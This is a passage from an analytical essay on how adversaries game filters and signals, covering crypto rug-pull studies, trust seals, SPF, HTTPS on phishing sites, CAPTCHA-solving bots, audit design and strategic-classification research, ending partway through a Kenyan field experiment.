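*How To Cook The Fragmented Rug Pull?* (Tran, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2025) reduces older rug-pull filters to a rule with three conditions. The rule treats a pool as a rug pull only if its creator kept control of the LP tokens, a single sale or withdrawal took more than 90% of the pool's valuable reserve, and the owner's address made that transaction. The creator in the example meets all three conditions because he still held his LP tokens, took 94% of the ETH at once, and sold from his own address.

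A rule that requires all three conditions together is easy to game, because the opponent only has to make one of them false and can pick whichever takes the least effort. In a filter that adds up points, the other two signals would still count toward his score.

A scammer can evade the condition on size by splitting the sale into smaller ones. This costs little because the pool's pricing formula bases the proceeds on the total number of tokens sold, not the number of sales, apart from fees and other people's trades in between. Selling through other wallets (addresses that hold and trade tokens) evades the condition on ownership, and new wallets cost almost nothing. Tran and colleagues call a scam that uses either or both methods a fragmented rug pull.

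They also state when splitting is worthwhile. If *vⱼ* is the value of sale *j*, the scam still pays as long as

Σ (*vⱼ* − *slip*(*vⱼ*)) − *G* ≥ *V*ₘᵢₙ

Here *slip* is the loss from the fall in price that the sale itself causes, *G* is the total of the fees and *V*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest profit the scammer would accept. This minimum may be well below the most he could make, since Tran and colleagues argue that many scammers would accept less money for a lower risk of detection. He can therefore accept any change to a signal that leaves him at least *V*ₘᵢₙ, and splitting the sale and hiding the seller both leave him well above it.

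To find out how common such scams are, the researchers collected data on 384,029 pools from six Ethereum exchanges from November 2018 to March 2025. They kept the 303,614 pools that were active for at most 100 days and labelled 105,434 of them, about 35%, as fragmented rug pulls. Among the labelled pools, the share with only one selling wallet fell from 57% in 2019 to 28.3% in 2024, and the share in which the owner's wallet took part in the selling fell from 65% to 24%. Pools with one selling wallet had about three sales on average, all within half a day, while those with several had 80 to 100 over roughly one to two weeks.

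Tran and colleagues read these figures as evidence that scammers adapted to the older filters.

### Weak points in the Ethereum figures

The trend starts with only 76 labelled pools from 2019, compared with 8,195 from 2020 and 39,351 from 2023. By 2020–2022, the share of pools with owner sales had already fallen to between 25% and 30%, so it changed little while the number of labelled pools grew several times over. The share with a single selling wallet was 28.0% across all years and 28.3% in 2024, so there is no sign of a decline after the first small cohorts.

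The definition also excludes any pool in which the owner made a very large sale, so the falling share of owner sales is a trend among pools that already lacked the classic pattern. Showing that scammers switched from classic to fragmented rug pulls would require yearly counts of both, and the paper gives only one.

The paper also reports no manual check of its labels and no error rate. The definition requires that the creator kept the LP tokens, that the owner made no sale above the 90% limit and that the pool was short-lived. It does not require that the pool lost most of its money or that the sellers were connected to the creator. The paper counts only "inflated" sales, those from an inflated supply of the token, but gives no rule for telling them apart from ordinary ones. An honest token that failed within two months as its holders sold out might well get the same label. The paper mentions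 a plan to vary the 90% limit between 70% and 95%, which would have been a useful check, but gives no results.

Two of the most active "scammer" addresses in the paper may be shared software that anyone can trade through, rather than one person's wallet. The paper prints the first three and last five characters of each address. One entry matches an address that Etherscan's *Transaction Details*, a page from a public record of Ethereum transactions, labels as Uniswap's Universal Router. Uniswap is the exchange that hosts 98% of the pools in the study, and it describes this router as its preferred entry point for trades. Another entry matches a router address in Uniswap's *Arbitrum Deployments*. That list covers a different network, and Uniswap warns that addresses can differ between networks, but eight matching characters are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

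The paper attributes $139 million in profit to these two addresses, out of $150 million for the five on its list. If they are routers, most of that sum probably reflects trades by many unrelated people. The mistake could also affect the main trend, because an owner who sold through a router might appear in the data as a non-owner, which would make owner sales look rarer than they were.

The individual cases are better evidence that fragmented rug pulls exist. In the Safereum scam, for example, the security firm CertiK identified coordinated selling by about a dozen wallets, which made small sales and sent the profits to a shared wallet. Such cases show that scammers can get around the older rule, but not that a third of short-lived pools are scams of this kind.

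### Giving up control of the pool

Tran and colleagues consider only one of the three conditions, the creator's control of the LP tokens, safe from gaming. They argue that a creator who burns or locks the LP tokens can no longer withdraw the reserves or sell into the pool, so his return must be lower than in a classic rug pull. They state this as an inequality without deriving it.

The part about selling is wrong, because a seller needs the new token, not LP tokens. The creator in the example took 37.5 ETH from the pool without using his LP tokens, and could have had 40 by redeeming them. Burning them in advance would have cost him 2.5 ETH and left him a profit of 27.5. His return falls, consistent with the inequality, but the scam is still profitable, and the paper's model allows scammers to accept less than the maximum. Elsewhere, the paper lists locking or redistributing LP tokens as a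 way to evade the older rule.

Scammers on another blockchain, Solana, seem to have reached the same conclusion. *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "pump-and-dump" scams in which the people behind a token "may voluntarily renounce LP tokens" to make the project look fair. Buyers treat giving up control as a sign of honesty. Once they have driven up the price, the scammers sell large numbers of tokens that they had allocated to themselves at the start.

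Chen and colleagues do not count how many scammers do this, so the tactic could be common or rare. It does not depend on Solana, since the example's calculation uses the same pricing formula as most Ethereum pools. The Ethereum study could not have found such cases because its definition excludes every pool whose creator burned or locked the LP tokens. Chen and colleagues advise users not to rely on locked liquidity as a sign of safety. A scammer can still profit after giving up his LP tokens, but only if money leaves the pool.

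### Rug pulls on Solana

Creating a token on Solana takes seconds and costs less than $20. All ordinary tokens run on the same official program, so scammers cannot hide malicious functions in a token's code, as some do on Ethereum. They have to cheat in how they issue, promote and trade the token.

Chen and colleagues began with 68 reports of fraud, from which they confirmed 117 rug-pull tokens. Three researchers sorted these by how the scammers made their money:

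- In 89 cases it was a pump-and-dump.
- In 26 cases the scammers withdrew the pool's reserves.
- In 2 cases they used the "freeze authority", a power to lock other people's token accounts, so that buyers could not sell.

The researchers then turned these patterns into labelling rules and applied them to 100,063 tokens that appeared on three large Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025. The rules labelled 76,469 of them, or 76%, as rug pulls. Of these, 60,402 were pump-and-dumps, 15,606 were withdrawals and 461 were cases of freezing.

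A hand check of 382 randomly sampled labelled tokens found one mistake, an error rate of 0.26%, with an upper limit of 1.45% at 95% confidence. The mislabelled token started like a rug pull, but its community took it over and revived it. In a sample of 100 tokens without the label, 9 turned out to be rug pulls that unfolded over three to seven days, too slowly for the 24-hour observation window. If that rate holds for the other unlabelled tokens, the rules missed about 2,100 scams.

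This is much better validation than in the Ethereum study, but the audit mainly tested whether the labels fit the rules' own definitions. The auditors counted a label as wrong only if the token's history did not fit the definition, or if later evidence showed that the suspicious behaviour was not part of a rug pull. Under the pump-and-dump rule, a token qualifies if trading has almost stopped, the number of holders has fallen by more than 73% and the pool's token balance has steadily declined. The rule doesn't require that the creator or his associates did the selling, and a worthless token that people bought on impulse and then abandoned could have much the same history.

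Such counts depend heavily on definitions. Chen and colleagues cite one earlier estimate that about 55% of new Solana tokens or pools become rug pulls, and another that 93% of pools on a single exchange were suspect. Their own figure of 76% falls between the two. It is strong evidence that most new tokens collapse quickly, but weaker evidence of how many were designed to.

### What scammers pay to look legitimate

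A buyer or a filter might look at a token's trading volume and number of holders. Chen and colleagues describe how scammers can fake both. In wash trading, a group trades a token between its own accounts to suggest high demand. Network fees on Solana average $0.00025 per transaction, so a thousand transactions cost about 25 cents. Spreading the tokens over many accounts makes ownership look less concentrated and hides who is preparing to sell. These methods need not reduce the scam's profit, because the group still owns all of the tokens.

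Faking a project's public presence takes more work, and most scammers don't try. Only 19% of the labelled tokens listed an account on the social network X, and 14% listed a website. Of those websites, 29% were genuine and working. Scammers more often borrowed a reputation by using a familiar name or trading symbol, which takes no extra work. Chen and colleagues found 1,030 tokens whose names imitated well-known tokens or brands, such as "USDTea" after the dollar-linked token USDT. Another 3,203 carried a familiar trading symbol unrelated to their name.

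Scammers' profits help to explain which signals they change. Chen and colleagues traced at least $151 million in losses, or about $2,000 per labelled token. Of this, $133 million was in SOL, Solana's own currency, and came from many small scams. The median address that profited in SOL took about 6 SOL, a tenth of the average. They also identified 78 large groups, each with more than 50 addresses and tokens combined. The median group made $5,052, and the median number of tokens per group was 48.5, which suggests a profit of around $100 for a typical token. At that level, a scammer can afford thousands of wash trades but hardly a convincing website. Scammers also have little reason to build one while Solana lets tokens go on sale without it.

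Chen and colleagues compared their 117 confirmed scams with 65 legitimate tokens to see which signals separate the two. The table gives the medians. "DeFi" (decentralised finance) transactions are those with exchanges and similar services.

| Signal | Scam tokens | Legitimate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | 17 minutes | 375 days |
| Number of holders | 9 | 41,026 |
| Growth of the pool's reserves | 7.6% | 4,636% |
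| DeFi transactions | 2 | 92,363 |
| Share of these on the first day | 100% | 0% |
| Transactions per hour | 0.08 | 299 |

The people behind the typical confirmed scam evidently made no serious attempt to fake its activity. Wash trading produces many transactions, but three-quarters of these tokens had at most two DeFi transactions. Chen and colleagues describe wash trading from individual cases and don't say how often it occurs.

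The way the researchers chose the legitimate tokens accounts for part of the very large differences in the table. Each token had to be verified by Jupiter, a service that routes trades across Solana's exchanges, and have an "Organic Score", Jupiter's rating of genuine trading activity, of at least 80. Five of the tokens were less than a month old, but at least three-quarters were more than five months old. Because the researchers selected tokens for real activity, finding that these tokens are active is weak evidence of how honest tokens behave in general.

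The comparison leaves out honest tokens that hardly anyone bought. Such a token might have nine holders and two transactions, like the median scam, and a filter trained on the scam and legitimate groups would probably block it. A scammer who paid for a few thousand wash trades would move his token's transaction count towards the legitimate group's, while the count for an honest creator who bought none would stay low.

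## When harmful items look better than honest ones

Honest people get their scores as a by-product of doing something else, such as attracting buyers to a token, while adversaries design their items to score well. If enough adversaries do this, a high score can become evidence that an item is gamed.

### How a high score becomes a warning

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 items and passes those that score at least 60. Honest people sent 9,000 of them, whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. Opponents sent the other 1,000, which are all harmful, and tuned them to the filter so that their scores have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 5.

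About 25% of the honest items and nearly all of the gamed ones pass the filter. Among items that pass, honest ones score 69 on average and gamed ones score 75, while blocked items average about 44. Gamed items make up 10% of what the filter receives but about 31% of what it passes.

| Score | Honest items | Gamed items | Gamed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 (blocked) | 6,728 | 1 | almost 0% |
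| 60 to 70 | 1,451 | 157 | 10% |
| 70 to 80 | 616 | 683 | 53% |
| Above 80 | 205 | 159 | 44% |

The odds that an item with score *x* is gamed are the overall odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by a ratio:

odds(*x*) = (1/9) × *g*(*x*) / *h*(*x*)

Here *g*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) are the heights of the gamed and honest bell curves at *x*. A score is evidence of gaming wherever *g* is larger than *h*, which in this example is between about 66 and 90. Between 73 and 83, that evidence is strong enough that an item is more likely to be gamed than honest. A score above 90 is evidence of honesty, but only because the example gives gamed scores such a narrow spread.

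The example also assumes that opponents score higher than they need to. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, opponents who know the filter add only as many points as they need, so their items would score just above 60. If all 1,000 scored between 60 and 65, they would make up 54% of the items in that range and none of those above it. They would also score lower than the average honest item that passes. Opponents have a reason to aim higher if they don't know the threshold, if scores fluctuate, or if extra points take almost no effort to gain.

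### When faking pays better than earning

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 when a signal can separate two groups. In his example, employers can see how much education workers have but not how productive they are. Productive workers are worth a wage of 2 and the others a wage of 1. Getting *y* units of education costs a productive worker *y*/2 and the others *y*, because the others find studying harder. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units, a productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, while the others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't. Education then identifies the productive workers even if it teaches them nothing. If it cost both groups the same, either both would get it or neither would.

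The same reasoning applies to a filter if we also let the value of passing differ. Someone acquires a signal when passing is worth more to him than the signal costs. The signal works if this holds for honest senders and fails for opponents. It points the wrong way if more opponents than honest senders find it worthwhile, which can happen for two reasons:

- Passing may be worth more to the opponent. A scammer who plans to empty a liquidity pool tonight will pay more to look popular today than someone who made a token for fun.
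- Faking may cost less than earning. A wash trade costs a fraction of a cent, while an honest creator has to persuade a stranger to buy.

Honest senders may also not know that the signal matters. The job applicant whose portfolio email vanished would have added two office words if someone had told her to.

Neither condition always holds. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who target ordinary internet users have finite gains and real costs, and must expect a profit.

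### Trust seals on websites

The best-measured case of harmful sites looking better than honest ones involves the privacy seals that websites bought in the 2000s. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied about half a million popular websites, of which 924 carried a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices.

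Edelman judged the sites by their behaviour, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its robots typed a new email address into each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Of the certified sites, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 uncertified ones (2.5%). One certified site, which promised "free" gifts, generated 485 emails a week to a single address.

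Certified sites tend to be more complex, and a site with more forms and downloads has more ways to fail. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads. It also persisted with controls for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

A TRUSTe seal could cost up to $7,999 a year. In Datamation's summary of Edelman's explanation, questionable sites that want to look good have the money for a seal, while trustworthy ones may not be able to afford it. Edelman adds that if the first sites to get a seal are reliable, visitors learn to trust it, and worse sites can then profit from that trust until visitors realise the seal has become less reliable. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed the tests, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures are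 based on past members' later behaviour, so they would be misleading if many sites had changed.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither fact shows how certified sites compare with the rest. A better objection is that the two organisations measured different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. That may excuse TRUSTe, but it doesn't help a visitor who took the seal as a sign of safety. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

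A competing seal from BBBOnLine, which checked applicants more closely, showed no significant reversal. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1.0%) failed, too few to show that the seal identified better sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that certified sites were worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants. Edelman's yearly figures end in 2006, so the TRUSTe reversal may not hold for seals today.

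### Sender authentication

In email, Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of an internet domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. A receiving server can then check whether a message came from the domain it names. Spammers can pass this check by registering their own domains and publishing records for them. News stories in 2004 reported that here, too, spam looked better than honest mail, but the figures behind the stories don't establish that.

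CipherTrust, an email security company, examined about two million messages sent to its customers between May and July. According to LinuxSecurity, only about 5% came from domains with a valid record, and slightly more of those were spam than legitimate. A news report quoted by Skoll (2004), in *OT but interesting hopefully*, said there was 34% more spam than legitimate mail, so about 57% of those messages were spam.

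Whether this was a reversal depends on what share of email was spam. Edelman's paper states that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. If spam was 57% of all mail, spam and legitimate mail passed the SPF check equally often, so a pass gave a filter no useful information. If spam was 70%, about 4% of spam and about 7% of legitimate mail passed, so a pass was still evidence that a message was legitimate. Most email was already spam in 2004, so the second case is quite possible.

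A second company, MX Logic, found that 16% of more than 400,000 spam messages came from domains with SPF records, according to iTnews' *Spammers using new email authentication protocol*. Some spammers had therefore adopted SPF, but a count of spam alone can't show that they used it more than honest senders did.

Bortzmeyer (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, called the CipherTrust study "very weak" and noted that it mentioned a type of record that did not exist yet. SPF records were very uncommon in the spam he received, which he explained by saying that few sites checked for them, so spammers had no incentive to publish any. One mailbox is little evidence, but his explanation fits the conditions for a reversal, since no one has a reason to adopt a signal that brings no benefit.

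Skoll joked that filters should simply penalise mail that passes SPF, and said that SpamAssassin, a filter that learns its weights from data, would do this automatically if the reported figures were true. The penalty might not work for long, because spammers could delete their SPF records, and it would then fall on honest senders who kept theirs. These counts all date from SPF's early days, when about 95% of mail came from domains without a valid record, so they are of little use for judging email now.

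### Phishing sites and HTTPS

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and browsers used to mark it with a padlock. The padlock showed that the connection was private, but the site could still be a phishing site, which imitates a trusted one to steal passwords. HTTPS requires a certificate, and Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites* notes that certificates traditionally cost money, which made HTTPS expensive for phishers until several services began giving certificates away.

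In the third quarter of 2017, 25% of phishing sites used HTTPS, according to APWG (2018), an industry association that tracks phishing. Thubron (*More phishing websites are using HTTPS to appear legitimate*) reports that 65% of the pages Firefox users loaded in one month that year used HTTPS. Page loads are weighted towards large, popular sites, but the difference is big enough that HTTPS was probably still a sign that a site was honest.

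Three years later, phishing sites had become more likely than websites in general to use HTTPS. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2020) gives the shares using it in the third quarter of 2020 as 80% of phishing sites and 66.8% of all websites. HTTPS therefore multiplied the odds that a site was a phishing site by only 1.2. If 1 site in 1,000 was a phishing site, the rate among sites with HTTPS was about 1.2 in 1,000.

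Even this small difference may be partly due to how the sites were counted. The phishing figure counts sites that had HTTPS enabled, while the general figure counts only those that used it by default. The security company F5 separately found valid certificates on 72% of phishing sites in 2020, according to Intelligent CIO Europe. Using that figure would reduce the gap to about 5 percentage points.

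There is better evidence that phishers adopted HTTPS deliberately. Phishers who break into someone else's site may get its HTTPS by accident, but they have to set it up themselves on their own domains. PhishLabs analysed HTTPS phishing sites that imitated two heavily targeted brands in 2017 and found that nearly three-quarters were on domains the phishers had registered, compared with slightly under half of all phishing sites in 2016.

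Phishers also mostly chose cheap certificates. PhishLabs examined 53,189 certificates on phishing sites for APWG in 2020 and found that 91.3% were of the type with the weakest checks and 0.1% were of the type with the strictest. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free, had issued 40% of phishers' certificates. Spence's model predicts this pattern, but we would need the same figures for honest sites to know whether a certificate with strict checks was good evidence of honesty.

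The share of phishing sites using HTTPS stalled at 83% in early 2021, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021). By May 2023, Google considered the padlock misleading enough to announce its removal from Chrome, in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), on the Chromium Blog. The post states that HTTPS had become the norm and that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS". A signal that nearly every site has can't separate honest sites from harmful ones, so HTTPS, which had gone from a sign of honesty to a slight sign of phishing, became almost useless as a sign of either.

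### Bots that solve CAPTCHAs better than people

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from automated programs, or bots. It relies on people finding the puzzle easier than bots do. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with the best bot results in earlier research.

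| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick a box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Read distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Select images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Select images (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slide a puzzle piece (Geetest) | 28–30 | not known | 5.3 | 96% |

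The bots were usually faster than people, and they were more accurate wherever the table gives both figures. A website that judged visitors only by speed and correct answers would favour these bots over people. Some CAPTCHAs therefore also look for bot-like behaviour. The sliding puzzles, for example, check the timing and accuracy of the movement, so a visitor who does too well may look suspicious.

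The comparison probably exaggerates the bots' lead over people. Searles and colleagues took the bot results from other papers, whose puzzles may have differed from those in their own study. Those bots were also the best that researchers had reported, and an ordinary spammer's bot may be worse. For distorted text, the human accuracy figure measures how often participants gave the same answer, and it rises from 65% to 85% overall if capitalization is ignored. For image selection in reCAPTCHA, the bot's lead in accuracy is only four percentage points, and the fastest group of people was faster than the bot.

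The results are still strong evidence that, by 2023, solving a puzzle correctly no longer showed that a visitor was human. We can't use them to estimate the difference today, because both the puzzles and the programs that solve them have changed since.

### Scams that make no effort to look good

Many opponents never try to outscore honest items. The Solana scam tokens, for example, had a median of 9 holders. Other opponents remove bad signals without adding good ones. Of the domains that phishers registered in Brazil in the third quarter of 2020, 63% contained neither a company's name nor a lure such as "sale", up from 33% in 2019. Defenders can easily search for such words, according to APWG's report. A phishing site only needs to look ordinary, and leaving out these words achieves that.

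Some scammers even gain from looking implausible. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considers emails that promise a share of a fortune to recipients who first send money. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the fortune and 34% named a different West African country, although many people already associated such stories with fraud.

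Sending scam emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes hours. Suppose that a wasted correspondence costs the scammer $15 of his time and a successful one brings in $500 after costs. A believable email draws 1,000 replies, and 20 of those people pay. He makes $10,000 from them but wastes $14,700 on the other 980, so he loses $4,700 overall. An absurd email drives away most of the people who would have wasted his time. It draws only 50 replies, but 12 of those people pay. He makes $6,000 from them and wastes $570 on the other 38, which leaves him with $5,430.

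Herley infers this motive from a model. The catalogue records what scammers wrote, not what they earned, so it can't confirm the motive. The explanation also concerns how the story looks to a reader. The email still has to pass a spam filter, so a scammer could tell an absurd story and carefully game the signals that the filter scores.

### Finding a reversal with random audits

A filter's operator can detect a reversal by taking random samples of both passed and blocked items, finding out which are harmful, and plotting the harmful rate against the score. If the filter works, the rate falls as the score rises. Suppose that the 10,000 items in the first example arrive together with 500 crude scams whose scores average 20, with a standard deviation of 5. The audit would then find roughly these rates:

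| Score | Decision | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | block | 37% |
| 30 to 60 | block | 0.2% |
| 60 to 70 | pass | 10% |
| 70 to 80 | pass | 53% |
| Above 80 | pass | 44% |

In this table, the filter scores the crude scams correctly but not the gamed items. Even with a higher threshold of 70, more than half of the items that still passed would be harmful.

Labels from blocked items alone would give the opposite impression. In the first two rows, the harmful rate drops from 37% to 0.2% as the score rises, so the operator would conclude that the score works well and that items above 60 are even safer. Only one of the 1,000 gamed items was blocked, so the blocked pile would have looked almost the same if the opponents had sent none, and checking it can't reveal how many got through. Retraining the filter on its own decisions, with blocked items labeled harmful and passed ones labeled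 honest, would be worse, because it would train the filter to classify gamed items as honest.

The operator should sample each score band separately. In a random sample of 300 from the whole stream, only about ten items would have scored above 80. With 100 from each band, the estimate would usually be within 6 percentage points of the true rate for the 60–70 band and within 10 for the 70–80 band, close enough to tell 10% from 53%. Smaller differences need larger samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one Edelman found, 5.4% against 2.5%, an auditor would need about 700 sites with the seal and 700 without.

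An audit has to measure harm by some means other than the signals the filter scores, or the gamed items will fool the auditor too. SiteAdvisor's robots signed up at websites and counted the emails that followed, whether or not the site had a trust seal. Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample, because they come only from people who notice the harm and know where to report it. TRUSTe, which issues trust seals, received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and, by Edelman's account, concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

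Blocked items can be harder to audit than passed ones. An email provider can read a blocked message, but a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To find out, it has to approve a small random share of the applicants its filter would reject, and accept the losses on those who don't repay.

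## Setting the rule in anticipation of gaming

Besides auditing for gaming after it happens, a designer can anticipate it by choosing a rule that will sort people correctly once they have responded to the rule. Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter did this for disguised spam. Strategic classification extends the idea to everyone who wants to pass the filter, including people who deserve to pass.

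### A game with two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might want to count books. But books are cheap, and parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with unread books.

In the model, the designer moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 to items that pass and −1 to those it blocks. Each agent knows the rule. He starts with signals *x* and changes them to the *x′* that maximises

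*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

where *c* is the manipulation cost. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a blocked agent moves if he can reach some passing *x′* for less than 2, and otherwise stays where he is. The designer wants the decision on *x′* to match what the agent deserved at *x*, and picks the rule that does this most often after everyone has moved.

Suppose that 1,000 sellers apply to an online marketplace. Their natural scores, meaning their scores without any gaming, are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and sellers at 60 or above are reliable. Passing is worth $10 to a seller and each extra point costs $1, so a seller will raise his score by up to 10 points. If the marketplace sets its threshold at 60, everyone between 50 and 60 pays to reach it, and 100 unreliable sellers get in. If it sets the threshold at 70, sellers who start below 60 give up because they would have to spend more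 than $10, while everyone at 60 or above can still pass. The marketplace then sorts all the sellers correctly, but reliable sellers between 60 and 70 have to game the score to get in, which costs $5 for one who starts at 65.

The shift works because every seller has the same costs. Suppose 100 of the sellers, also spread evenly from 0 to 100, are opponents who pay only $0.25 a point. They can move 40 points.

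| Threshold | Unreliable ordinary sellers who pass | Unreliable opponents who pass | Reliable ordinary sellers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 85 | 0 | 15 | 135 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 270 |

A threshold of 100 stops every opponent who starts below 60, but it also blocks the ordinary sellers between 60 and 90. Each point above 70 blocks one more unreliable seller and nine more reliable ones. The marketplace should therefore stay at 70 unless it considers letting in an unreliable seller more than nine times as bad as turning away a reliable one.

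### Easy costs and hard costs

With a single score, the designer only has to find the right threshold. With many signals, the difficulty depends on the form of the manipulation cost. Hardt and colleagues concentrate on costs they call separable, which in the simplest case look like this:

*c*(*x*, *x′*) = max{0, *g*(*x′*) − *g*(*x*)}

Here *g* measures the effort needed to produce each combination of signals, and an agent who switches combinations expends only the increase in *g*. Switching between two combinations with the same value of *g* takes no effort, so no rule can separate agents who start at the same value. The designer's best rule is therefore a threshold on *g*.

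Finding that threshold is quick. The designer takes labelled examples from before the rule existed, works out which would pass each candidate threshold after any gaming worth the effort, and counts the mistakes. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the threshold with the fewest mistakes is almost certainly close to the best possible rule. Their formula requires about 1.75 million examples to come within 5 percentage points of the best accuracy with 95% confidence, but this guarantee covers the worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

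Separable costs suit some problems better than others. For a spammer, *g* can stand for the sales he gives up by changing a message, and a rewrite that sells just as well is free. For the marketplace sellers, the formula can give odd results. If a customer review costs $2 to fake and a product photo costs $1, a seller could delete two photos and get a fake review for nothing. Lowd and Meek's cost function avoids this refund by adding up a charge for every change, but it isn't separable.

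For general cost functions, the designer's problem becomes NP-hard. Each item that the filter passes also lets in everyone for whom imitating it is worth the cost. These groups of imitators overlap, so the designer can't decide about one item without considering the others. Hardt and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if the designer knows what every agent deserves and the costs behave like ordinary distances. Their proof rules out fast methods that get within a margin of the best rule that shrinks as the population grows, but not fast methods that always get within a fixed margin, such as 1 percentage point. In a middle case, an opponent has several ways of gaming, each with a separable cost, and uses the one with the lowest cost. The same approach works there, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways.

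Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how hard it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 signals, rating the removal of a web link or phone number as ten times harder than adding words. They then simulated spammers for whom the actual difficulty differed from the estimates given to the filter. Even when there was only a small amount of gaming, the method was more accurate than a standard linear classifier.

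The filter in this experiment took its weights from the assumed costs and used the spam labels only to set the threshold, so it ignored much of the evidence in the data on how spam differs from honest reviews. A hybrid that mixed in the standard classifier's weights was often more accurate. Nobody tried to game either filter, and Hardt and colleagues describe their cost figures as "rather arbitrary".

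### What honest people pay

The marketplace makes fewer mistakes at a threshold of 70 than at 60, but the higher threshold makes things harder for reliable sellers. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that whenever an institution gains by making its rule stricter against gaming, the "social burden" on the people it judges also rises.

We can measure that burden as the average amount a reliable seller would have to spend to pass. For ordinary sellers it is zero at a threshold of 60, $1.25 at 70 and $20 at 100, which is twice what passing is worth to them. A higher burden doesn't always benefit the institution, since raising the threshold from 70 to 100 also increases the total number of mistakes.

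Milli and colleagues also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Suppose some reliable sellers work long hours elsewhere, so each point costs them $2 and they can raise their scores by only 5 points. At a threshold of 70, the marketplace blocks those who start between 60 and 65, even though they are just as reliable as the sellers who pass. Those who start between 65 and 70 pay twice as much as other sellers with the same starting score.

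### Giving a gameable signal less weight

When a decision is a matter of degree, such as how much to lend, a designer can reduce gaming by making the decision depend less on the signal. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how people manipulate data more when a decision responds to the data more strongly, which makes the data less informative about those people.

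Suppose that a lender wants to set each credit limit equal to a borrower's natural signal *x*, but sees only the gamed version. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a borrower shifts the signal in proportion to its weight *β*, so the lender sees *x* + *βg*, where *g* measures how easily that borrower can game. If *g* were the same for everyone, the lender could subtract the shift. Suppose instead that it varies, that it is unrelated to *x*, and that both have a variance of 1. After correcting for the average shift, the lender's expected squared error is

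(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first term grows as the weight falls, because a low weight flattens real differences between borrowers. The second term is the noise from gaming, which grows quickly with the weight. A weight of 1 would give no error if nobody gamed, but with gaming it gives an error of 1, no better than ignoring the signal and giving everyone the same limit. The best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

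The lender has to commit to this weight, because the data will keep seeming to justify a higher one. A statistician who analysed the signals that borrowers produce at a weight of 0.59 would recommend 0.74. That would be right if borrowers did not change their behaviour, but they would respond to the higher weight by gaming more. The recommended weight equals the weight in use only at about 0.68, where the error is 0.32. Frankel and Kartik therefore argue that a designer should deliberately give the data less weight than such an analysis would recommend.

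When a rule uses several signals, the designer can also move weight from those that are easy to game to those that are hard to game. Standard methods for simplifying a rule may do the reverse. LASSO, for example, shrinks all the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), LASSO first dropped the signal that was hard to manipulate, because the easy one had been slightly more predictive before anyone had a reason to game it.

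### A field experiment in Kenya

The same three economists tested the approach on people who were trying to game a rule for money. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install their app, which tracked phone use the way Kenya's digital lenders do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people based on a guess about a personal characteristic, such as income.

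The experiment ran in weekly rounds, of three kinds:

- In control weeks, people received a fixed payment whatever they did, so the app recorded their natural behaviour.
- In simple weeks, the app rewarded one behaviour, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the amount at random to measure manipulation costs.
- In complex weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income.

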